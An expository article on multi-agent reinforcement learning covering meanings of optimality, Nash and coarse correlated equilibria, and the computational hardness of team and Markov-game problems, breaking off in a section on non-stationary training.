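# Multi-agent reinforcement learning without optimality guarantees, and what testing can show instead

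## Policies, games and the meanings of "optimal"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents into one environment. They might be robots in a warehouse, traffic signals along a road or bidders in a market. The agents all learn at the same time, so the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others are doing at that stage of training.

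"Optimal" has a settled meaning for a single agent but several meanings when there are multiple agents. A pair of agents can satisfy one of these meanings while falling far short of another.

### One agent

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

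The standard model of a one-agent problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and a probability for each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. Suppose the agent can see the state, and there are few enough states to list in a table. Then an optimal policy exists, it needs no randomness, and simple methods find it. Write V(s) for the best expected return obtainable from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

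V(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. Choosing the maximising action in every state then gives an optimal policy.

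Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell is about 0.857, and the optimal policy moves right everywhere. Fifty sweeps cut the initial error to roughly half a percent of its size, so the user knows when to stop.

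Unlike sweeping, Q-learning doesn't require knowledge of the probabilities. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every step, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·). In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) recall the classical result that the table converges to the optimal values, given conditions on how the agent explores and on how the size of the updates changes over time.

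Few problems of practical interest fit in a table. Modern systems instead use a neural network, which can estimate values for states that were not in its training data, but this weakens the guarantee even for a single agent. Correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for many others, and the target for each correction comes from the same network that is being corrected. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described plain Q-learning with deep networks as highly unstable. The remedies of the time were to compute targets from a temporarily frozen copy of the network and to train on randomly drawn past experience. These made training more stable in practice but did not restore the guarantee. Bista's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, lists assuming that convergence in tables carries over to neural networks as a common pitfall. Some of the uncertainty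 about multi-agent systems therefore comes from using neural networks and would exist with only one agent.

### Several agents

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends the MDP to several agents. They act in a shared state, each receives a reward, and their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state. Their policies together form the joint policy. The agents' rewards may be identical, as in a team, or exactly opposed, as in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side gains what the other loses. Their interests may also be mixed, partly shared and partly in conflict.

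Real-world teams rarely see everything, so they are usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which agents share one reward and each acts on its own partial observations of the state. A single agent with a partial view can keep a probability for each hidden state, update these probabilities with every observation, and lose nothing by forgetting the rest. Garrido-Merchán explains that this fails with two agents, because each must also predict what its partner will do, and the partner's actions depend on observations the agent never received.

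A common way to train such a team is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, a component called the critic receives every agent's observations and actions and scores them jointly. After training, each agent runs its own policy on its own observations, without the critic.

Splitting decisions among agents with different observations changes what counts as optimal. For example, suppose two agents receive a shared reward of 10 if both pick the side a fair coin landed on, and nothing otherwise. Only one agent sees the coin, and they cannot communicate. A central controller that sees the coin and chooses for both earns 10 every time, but separate agents can earn at most 5 on average because the uninformed one guesses right half the time. The team optimum is the joint policy with the highest expected shared return among those the agents can carry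 out using their own observations. A pair that averages 5 is therefore optimal, even though it earns half as much as the central controller.

### Best responses, optima and equilibria

Game theory supplies the other notions, defined here as in the standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). Uᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return under the joint policy π. A best response is a policy that maximizes Uᵢ when all the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy of independently acting agents in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can raise its own Uᵢ by changing its policy alone. One can check a candidate by fixing every agent's policy except one, solving the ordinary one-agent problem that remains, and seeing whether that agent could get a higher return, then repeating this for each agent.

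Consider a team game with two agents and two actions. The agents choose at the same moment and share the payoff.

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays left** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent plays right** | 0 | 2 |

"Both left" is the team optimum, and it is also a Nash equilibrium. Every team optimum is one, because if an agent could raise the shared return by changing only its own policy, the joint policy would not be optimal. "Both right" is also a Nash equilibrium, although it yields only 2 of the available 10, because an agent that switches to left alone reduces the payoff to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent plays left with probability 1/6. Both actions then have the same expected payoff, so neither agent gains by changing alone. Agents that have reached an equilibrium may therefore have an expected payoff of 10, 2 or about 1.67.

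A looser notion allows the agents to coordinate their randomness. A coordinator draws a joint action at random and gives each agent its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no agent gains on average by refusing in advance and committing to one fixed action (or, in a longer game, one fixed policy) while the others go along. A Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the agents' actions are drawn independently. According to *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2016), Moulin and Vial described the idea in 1978 without naming it. The notion is attractive because the average play of many simple learning rules ends up in the set of CCEs, while no comparable result holds for Nash equilibria in general.

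### Rock-paper-scissors and the floor

In the team game, an outsider could identify left as the best action, provided the partner can follow. Rock-paper-scissors has no such action, because the ranking of actions depends on how the opponent plays. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, paper averages 0.25 per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.25.

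Every deterministic policy can therefore lose every round. If the policy always plays rock, an opponent who knows this plays paper. A longer rule, such as "play whatever would have beaten the last throw", fares no better, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the next move. This differs from the one-agent case, where a deterministic policy is always good enough. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. A player who does this has an expected result of 0 whatever the opponent does.

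That last property holds in every two-player zero-sum game. In equilibrium the opponent's policy is a best response, so it maximizes the opponent's expected return and, because the game is zero-sum, minimizes the player's. The player's expected return in equilibrium is therefore a floor on its expected return when it uses the same policy against any other opponent, including one it has never met. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest expected return one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other player can hold it, and this number is called the value of the game. Lloyd Shapley extended the result to discounted zero-sum Markov games in 1953.

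In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result only on average, so a player who follows it can still lose ten rounds in a row. Another policy may also do better against a particular opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy breaks even on average, while paper would win every time.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) guarantees less than this. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a coordinator tells both players to make the same throw, choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each. Both earn 0, and neither would gain by committing in advance to a fixed throw, so the arrangement is a CCE. But a player told to throw rock knows that the opponent was told the same, and could win by switching to paper.

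Both steps of the floor argument fail outside two-player zero-sum games. One step was that an opponent who does well for itself does badly for the player. This is false in the team game, where an agent that plays its part in the "both right" equilibrium earns 0 instead of 2 if its partner plays left. The same problem arises when the players' interests only partly align. In the battle of the sexes, a couple prefers any evening together to one apart, but one of them would rather go to the opera and the other to the football. Going to the opera together is an equilibrium worth 2 to the one who prefers opera and 1 to the other, and going to the football together is an equilibrium with these payoffs reversed. If each goes to the event they prefer, both follow an equilibrium policy and get 0.

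The argument also assumed that there is only one opponent. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them, and if all three match, nobody pays. This game is zero-sum. When everyone tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain by changing alone, and each expects 0. But if two of the players always show heads while the third still tosses the coin, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. Each of the other two gains 0.5. An equilibrium rules out profitable changes by one agent at a time, but a coalition may still gain by changing together, as the introduction *Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out.

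### The dispute over equilibrium as a goal

For years, much of the field treated convergence to equilibrium as the mark of a good learning algorithm. *AWESOME*, a paper on the algorithm of that name, lists convergence to a Nash equilibrium in self-play (when all agents run the same algorithm) as one of two properties that a learning algorithm should have at minimum. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still describes convergence to a Nash equilibrium as the most common goal, but notes that others have challenged this goal.

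Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers would define a learning rule, ask whether it converged to a Nash equilibrium in certain games, and never say why anyone should want that. They separated five purposes such work might serve: computing equilibria, describing how people learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling a team, and earning a high reward against a given population of opponents. Convergence is a natural measure of success for only some of these purposes.

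One of their examples is a game in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player answers Down with Left, and they settle at the single-round equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 and 1. If the game repeats and the row player keeps playing Up, however, an attentive column player will switch to Right, and both do better, with 3 and 2. A learner that heads straight for the single-round equilibrium misses this chance to teach the other player through its own behaviour. Steady play of Up and Right can also be an equilibrium of the repeated game. But by the folk theorems, almost any combination of payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of a repeated game between patient players, provided each gets at least what the others could hold it down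 to, so reaching an equilibrium is not much of an achievement.

Their other example was the 2005 world championship in rock-paper-scissors, where 495 people entered and the winner claimed to read his opponents' minds. They observed that equilibrium players do not win such tournaments. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, were right to find this unconvincing, because 495 people choosing at random would also produce a champion. The relevant test is whether some strategy would do better than equilibrium play in expectation against the whole field. But Fudenberg and Levine agreed with the critics' main point that there had been a "rush to equilibrium" and that convergence should not be the main reason for interest in a learning rule.

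Young replied that the obvious alternative to equilibrium, asking that agents earn high payoffs, is clear with one agent but usually not in a game. An agent can only optimise given what the others do, and once all of them do so they are in some kind of equilibrium again. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, gave the contrasting example of robot soccer, in which 22 players make decisions ten times a second on incomplete information. He saw little hope of identifying any equilibrium there, and little use in trying.

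Young's objection does not apply to teams, because all the agents share one return and the meaning of "high" is unambiguous. Shoham and colleagues agree that when a designer controls all the agents, none of them is free to deviate, so the natural test is the value the joint policy achieves and the resources used to reach it. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium is a useful target because an equilibrium strategy guarantees each player a minimum expected payoff. Games with mixed interests are harder because someone has to choose the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, but in the only equilibrium both defect and get 1 each, so a designer who asks for equilibrium is asking for the worse outcome, perhaps without noticing. Garrido-Merchán holds that the 2006 critique remains unanswered. That seems too strong given Young's reply, but the accompanying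 advice to state the target and then evaluate against it is sound.

### Four claims behind the word "guarantee"

Even when it is clear what counts as optimal, "this method has optimality guarantees" can mean that an optimum exists, that someone can compute it in reasonable time, that a particular algorithm converges to it, or that a particular trained policy is near it. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the next.

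The existence of an optimal joint policy or an equilibrium is the easiest guarantee to establish. In a finite team problem with a fixed number of steps, each agent has a finite number of deterministic policies, so some joint policy is at least tied for best. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) shows that an equilibrium may not exist when agents can't play every policy. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if the players can't randomise. Neural networks of a given size also can't represent every policy.

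Even when an optimum is known to exist, it still has to be found. In the team game above, this means comparing four cells. In rock-paper-scissors, it means solving a small linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For large Dec-POMDPs, the computation required in the worst case is prohibitive.

Claims about convergence concern an algorithm and depend heavily on their conditions. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a table of values, endless exploration and an environment that doesn't change, and the last assumption fails when other agents are still learning. Some algorithms cannot represent the solution. For example, a Q-learner that always takes its top-rated action cannot play each throw in rock-paper-scissors with probability one third. An outcome the user did not want can also satisfy a convergence guarantee. In the team game, an algorithm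 proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium may end at "both right".

Somebody about to use a trained policy needs to know whether it is near the optimum. A policy can be near the optimum even if there is no theorem about its training. Anyone who sees the two agents playing left and has the payoff table can tell that 10 is the most they could get. An algorithm with an excellent proof can still produce a policy that is not near the optimum, since a result about the limit of endless training guarantees little about a network saved after a finite amount of it.

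"Near" is ambiguous too. One measure is the optimality gap, the difference between the best achievable return and the return of the policy tested. Another is how much any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone. Albrecht and colleagues show how much these measures can differ with a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player 100. Another outcome in that game gives each player 1, and from there one player could gain just 1 more by switching alone and the other nothing. Those possible gains would be the same if the 100 were a million. In the team game, neither player can gain by switching alone from "both right", yet the optimality gap there is 80 per cent.

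## How hard it is to compute an optimal joint policy

Comparing every joint policy works for a two-by-two payoff table, but a team that acts over many steps may have more joint policies than any computer could list. Finding the best one would then need a method that doesn't list them all. Computer scientists study whether this is feasible by measuring how computing time grows with the length of the problem's description. They usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

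Multi-agent problems can fail this standard for two reasons. Members of a team share a goal, but each has to act without knowing what the others have seen. In a Markov game, the players may all see the same state but have different goals, so a good policy for one depends on the policies of the rest. Both difficulties are severe in the worst case, but only the hardness result for teams holds without unproved assumptions.

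### Counting a team's policies

An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot see the full state, so it may need to remember everything it has observed. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) therefore defines an agent's policy as a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received so far.

Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations per step. Over two steps, each agent acts once before observing anything and once after its first observation. Its policy therefore needs an action for three histories: the empty one, and one for each possible first observation. With two choices for each history, an agent has 2³ = 8 deterministic policies, and the pair has 8 × 8 = 64 deterministic joint policies.

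| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |

Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations at every step. Over h steps, each agent has 2ʰ − 1 possible histories, and the number of policies it can follow is 2 to the power of 2ʰ − 1. A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would take about a second to check them all for four steps and 146 years for five.

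A large number of policies doesn't prove that a problem is hard, though. A central controller that receives both agents' observations and chooses both actions has far more policies than the team does. With four possible observations and four joint actions per step, it has 4⁸⁵ policies over four steps. But we can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step, because its best action after one history doesn't depend on what it would have done after another. If we count its own past actions as part of the history, there are 4,369 histories and four joint actions to compare at each, or about 17,500 comparisons.

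The separate agents can't split up the problem like this. An agent knows its own observations but not its partner's, so its action has to suit every series of observations the partner might have made, weighted by probability. What the partner plans to do in each case depends in turn on the agent's plans for observations the agent did not make, so the plans for all possible observations have to be chosen together.

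### The proof for teams

Bernstein and colleagues asked whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K over a given number of steps, where the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. They proved that with two or more agents this yes-or-no question is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), which means that it belongs to NEXP and is at least as hard as every other question in it. NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

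Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and since the team problem is NEXP-complete, it has none either. For most problems called intractable, such as finding the shortest round trip through many cities, the same conclusion would require a proof that P ≠ NP, which is still open. The single-agent version with a partial view is complete for another class, PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any PSPACE problem lacks a polynomial-time algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues also expected the team problem to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this is unproven.

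Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle provides some types of square tile, with rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and asks whether they can cover an n × n floor with a particular type in the top left corner. For a floor of 1,024 × 1,024, the team problem runs as follows:

1. Over 40 steps, the environment picks two positions on the floor at random, one binary digit at a time. Each agent sees the 20 digits of one position and nothing of the other.
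2. Each agent names a tile type for the position it saw.
3. The reward is 0 if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling, and −1 if they could not. Agents that saw the same position must name the same tile, and agents that saw neighbouring positions must name tiles that may lie next to each other.

Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both use the same valid tiling of the whole floor. The best expected reward is therefore 0 if a valid tiling exists and negative if none does. The problem has a short description because the state only has to track a few facts about the two positions, such as whether their digits have matched so far, but the policy has to specify 1,048,576 tiles. Each doubling of the floor's width adds four steps to the problem and quadruples the number of tiles.

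Combining the agents' observations doesn't make the problem easier if no agent can use the combined information. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action and influences nothing. The three agents' observations then jointly reveal the state, but the problem is as hard as before.

### Approximation and easier teams

Even a nearly optimal policy, which might be enough for an engineer, can be hard to find. The tiling construction does not show this immediately, because agents that memorise a tiling with a single error lose only when the environment picks the two positions involved, which happens once in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) episodes. But raising the penalty from 1 to 2⁴⁰, which takes only about 40 more binary digits to write down, raises the expected loss to at least 1 whenever no valid tiling exists. Anyone who could estimate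 the best return to within 0.4 could then solve the puzzle. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is NEXP-hard too. However, an error of 0.4 is tiny compared with a possible loss of a trillion, so the scaled-up puzzle is weak evidence about how hard it is to get within 1 per cent of the reward range, which an engineer might accept.

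Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, looked for restrictions that make the team problem easier. In one class they studied, each agent sees its own part of the state exactly, its actions and observations do not affect the other agents' parts, and only the reward connects the agents. Two robots that survey separate areas, with a bonus if both find something, would fit this description. Each agent can ignore its history, so its policy is a table with one entry for each local state and step. With 100 local states and 20 steps, that is 2,000 entries. These restrictions reduce the problem from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. A computer can then quickly check whether a given joint policy reaches a target value, although finding such a policy may still take exponential time. For some teams of this kind whose only task is to reach a goal at the lowest cost,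 Goldman and Zilberstein gave polynomial-time algorithms.

If agents can share everything they observe instantly and without penalty, the team can act as a single central controller. If their combined observations also determine the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

Infrastructure often violates the independence condition. The cars that one traffic signal releases arrive at the next, and a switch at one substation changes the load on others. Communication may be a more realistic way to reduce the difficulty, if it is fast and reliable enough for the task.

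### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

When players have different interests, the usual target is an equilibrium. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Theorists therefore use a different complexity class, PPAD (short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs"), to describe how hard it is to find one.

Its standard problem concerns an enormous network in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. We know one node where a path begins. That path must end somewhere, so at least one other endpoint exists, and the task is to find one. We have no map of the network, only two short programs that compute which nodes come before and after any given node. If node names have 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the arrows one at a time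 could take almost that many steps.

A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The hardness results for games therefore depend on an unproved assumption, unlike the result for teams.

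Golowich (2026) recalls in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game from its payoff table is PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks as a power of the table's size. An approximate equilibrium with error ε is one in which no player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If ε stays fixed as the game grows, a known method finds an approximate equilibrium in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The method searches through all small sets of actions, which is enough because Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had shown that some approximate equilibrium uses only about (log N)/ε² of each player's N actions. With 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 690 actions, ignoring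 constants, and an exhaustive search over sets of that size is infeasible.

Polynomial-time methods exist for coarser approximations. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best guarantee for two players is now about 0.31, so a player might still gain almost a third of the payoff range by switching strategies.

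### Coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) seems to avoid the problem, because linear programming finds one in polynomial time in a single-round game. One might expect the same in a Markov game, where play moves between states.

The difficulty depends on the form of the policy. A stationary Markov policy uses the same action probabilities whenever play returns to the same state, regardless of the time or how play got there. Many trained agents have policies of this type because their networks take the current observation as input and have no clock or memory. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that finding even an approximate stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard, even with just two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed permitted error. This result also applies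 to learning, since running a learning algorithm in a simulator is a way of computing a policy. No MARL algorithm can therefore learn these equilibria efficiently in all games of this type, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution.

Their proof relies on turn-taking. If only one player's action counts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions for a coordinator to correlate. Any CCE then yields a Nash equilibrium, so the known difficulty of computing Nash equilibria applies to CCEs too. This left open whether the hardness came only from the turn-taking.

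*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows that finding a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-complete even in games where a CCE need not yield a Nash equilibrium. In these games, both players' actions affect the rewards, but one player, the controller, determines every move from state to state. For example, two firms might share a power line and both bid for its capacity, while only one of them decides on maintenance. The problem is PPAD-complete even when each player has only two actions. It becomes easy if the controller's actions don't affect the rewards, because the other players can then settle on a CCE in each state separately, leaving the controller with a one-agent problem.

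### How a game can encode a circuit

Farina and colleagues start from a problem called Pure-Circuit. A circuit consists of variables connected by gates, and each gate restricts the values its variables may take. A NOT gate, for instance, must output 0 when its input is 1, and 1 when its input is 0. The circuit may contain loops, so one can't simply work forwards from the inputs. Some variables may take an undecided value between 0 and 1, which ensures that a solution exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

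The game has a state for each variable, and the players' behaviour in that state represents the variable's value. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. If the controller almost always chooses action 1 in a state, the other player must almost always choose 1 there too, since otherwise it would gain by ignoring the coordinator and always playing 1. This copies the value from the controller to the other player.

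The controller's immediate reward depends mainly on the other player's action, so the controller chooses its own action based on the state it leads to. In simplified form, a NOT gate gives the controller two options in the output variable's state. Action 0 leads to the input variable's state, which is worth more to the controller if the input is 1, meaning that the other player chooses 1 there. Action 1 leads to a final state with a fixed, middling value. The controller therefore chooses 0 when the input is 1 and 1 when the input is 0, as the gate requires.

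The other gates can be built similarly, so any approximate equilibrium of the game directly gives a solution to the circuit. A fast general method for finding equilibria would therefore also solve these circuits quickly.

### The conjectures of autumn 2026

Some of these results originally needed a stronger assumption than that PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm, because they concern a weaker version of the equilibrium condition. In a "perfect" CCE, no player can gain more than ε by deviating from any state. The weaker version limits only the average gain over the possible starting states, so the players may behave badly in a few rarely reached states. In the circuit, this means that a few gates may give the wrong output. Proving hardness for the weaker version at a fixed error therefore requires knowing that the circuit is hard to solve even when a small fraction of its gates may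 fail.

That statement is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein put forward in 2016. OpenAI proved it in September 2026 and released the result on 6 October as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof covers the original, stronger form of the conjecture, in which translating a PPAD problem into such a circuit makes it only slightly longer.

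| Result | Original assumptions | Assumption still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect stationary CCE is hard at a fixed error (Daskalakis and colleagues; Farina and colleagues) | PPAD ≠ P | PPAD ≠ P |
| Average-case version is hard at a fixed error (the same two papers) | PPAD ≠ P and PCP-for-PPAD | PPAD ≠ P |
| The quasipolynomial search for approximate Nash equilibria is close to the fastest possible (Golowich) | PCP-for-PPAD and PPAD-ETH | PPAD-ETH |

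PPAD-ETH, in the last row, is a PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The original hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. ETH holds that the worst-case time grows like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that one of the company's Claude models found on 16 October without human input, along with a computer-checked proof.

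The refutation does not extend to PPAD-ETH because the new algorithms save too little time. Deng and colleagues explain that these algorithms reduce the exponent from n to n divided by a power of log n. PPAD-ETH concerns the path-following problem described above, and its original wording already allowed for savings of this size. A much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, taking time 2 to the power √n for example, would have refuted PPAD-ETH as well, because one can write the path problem as a 3-SAT problem of roughly proportional length. The NEXP-completeness result for teams and the PPAD-hardness result for stationary CCE do not depend on either hypothesis.

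### What computers can solve efficiently

Two-player zero-sum Markov games are the main exception among games. Suppose both players see the state, a table can list the states and actions, and the discount factor γ is fixed. Lloyd Shapley's method from 1953 then works much like the repeated sweeps for a single agent. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with the value of a one-round game:

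V(s) = val[ r(s, a, b) + γE V(s′) ]

Here a and b are the two players' actions, and a small linear program computes the value, "val", for each state. The error shrinks as fast as with one agent, so reducing it to 1 per cent of its initial size takes 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999. Without discounting, this argument gives no limit on the number of sweeps. OpenAI's October release includes quasipolynomial algorithms for several related two-player games on graphs.

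Sweeping doesn't work for general games because a single state may have many equilibria that are worth different amounts to the players. Which equilibria a state has depends on how play continues from it, and that depends on the equilibria chosen in other states, so a stationary policy's choice in each state has to be consistent with the play that the whole policy produces.

Letting the policy depend on the step number removes this circularity. One starts at the last step, finds a CCE for each state by linear programming, records its value to each player, and moves back a step. Daskalakis and colleagues cut off a discounted game after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, since later rewards hardly matter. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 steps, so the policy needs 46 tables instead of one.

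This calculation requires knowing the game's rewards and transitions. When agents have to learn these by playing, earlier methods for finding such policies needed experience that grew exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm for which the required experience grows only in proportion to the number of agents. It needs no central coordinator as long as the agents share a source of randomness, such as the same list of random numbers loaded in advance.

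Shared randomness also helps in Farina and colleagues' games with one controller. If the agents draw a common random number at the start and use it to select a stationary policy for the entire run, simple learning rules can find a CCE efficiently. The common number correlates the agents' behaviour across states, which a stationary Markov CCE does not allow.

These positive results are about reaching an equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium may still be a poor outcome, like "both right" in the earlier team game.

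### From the worst case to a particular system

All these theorems describe how the computation needed in the worst case grows over an infinite family of problems. A particular power grid or communication network is a single problem with a fixed size and structure, so the NEXP-completeness of Dec-POMDPs doesn't show that nobody can find its optimal policy. The three-step team problem above is also a Dec-POMDP, and a laptop can check all 16,384 of its joint policies almost instantly. Larger systems may also be manageable if, say, each component affects only a few neighbours. The tiling puzzle is hard because one wrong answer anywhere on a huge floor can ruin the result and the agents cannot communicate, conditions that few control rooms share.

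A system can be hard to solve even if it belongs to a tractable class. "Polynomial time" for an MDP or a zero-sum Markov game means polynomial in the number of states, which can itself be astronomical. A network with 100 on/off switches has about 10³⁰ configurations, so an algorithm can't go through them all even once. The ETH refutation is an extreme example of how growth rates may be a poor guide to practical sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm merely tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

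To learn whether a particular system is hard to solve, someone has to study it. An exact solver may finish, or it may yield an upper bound on the optimal value that the trained policy nearly reaches. If the solver runs out of time, that shows only that this solver was too slow.

A neural network may find the optimal joint policy for a hard problem, but it may be difficult to verify that the policy is optimal. Suppose the agents in the tiling problem can decline to play, before they see anything, and take a guaranteed loss of half a trillionth instead. If a valid tiling exists, they should play, because they can then avoid any loss. If none exists, they should decline, because they would lose at least about a trillionth on average by playing. Checking that "always decline" is optimal therefore means proving that no valid tiling exists, and no polynomial-time method can do this for every puzzle.

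Equilibria in Markov games with a visible state are easier to check than to find, because checking stationary policies only requires solving an ordinary MDP for each player. If the number of states is manageable, it is therefore possible to verify an approximate equilibrium even when the training method that produced it has no guarantees.

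## Why learning need not end at an optimum

Learning algorithms can miss the optimum even in games small enough to solve by hand. In the climbing game, a team game with nine possible outcomes, several popular algorithms settle on a payoff of 7 when 11 is available. The failure comes from how the agents learn, not from computational hardness, since finding the largest of nine numbers is trivial. Each agent's problem changes while the others learn, and the group may settle on a poor equilibrium or cycle without converging. Some methods also can't represent the best solution.

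### A problem that changes during training

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses the term "induced MDP" for the one-agent problem that remains when the other agents' policies are fixed. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over what the other agents do, so they shift whenever another agent changes its policy, which researchers call non-stationarity.

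In the earlier team game, both agents earn 10 if they both play left, 2 if they both play right and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays left with probability q, left is worth 10q on average and right is worth 2(1 − q). Early in training, q might be 0.1. Right is then worth 1.8 and left only 1, so an agent is correct to learn to play right. If the partner later moves to q = 0.5, left is worth 5 and right 1. The agent's estimates were accurate when it made them but now favour the wrong action. Training on stored experience, which stabilises deep Q-learning for a single agent, can make this worse because the stored results come from the partner's old policy.

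Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) point out in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* that agents explore independently, so one agent's random exploration disturbs what the others learn. An agent may try the right action just as its partner tries a wrong one, and learn to rate its own action as bad.

Agents can fail even when each plays the best response to the other's last action. Suppose one plays left and the other right, so they earn 0. If both then switch, they earn 0 again, and they keep swapping actions forever if they continue to respond this way. If only one switches, their actions match, and they earn 10 if the agent playing right switches to left, or 2 if the agent playing left switches to right.

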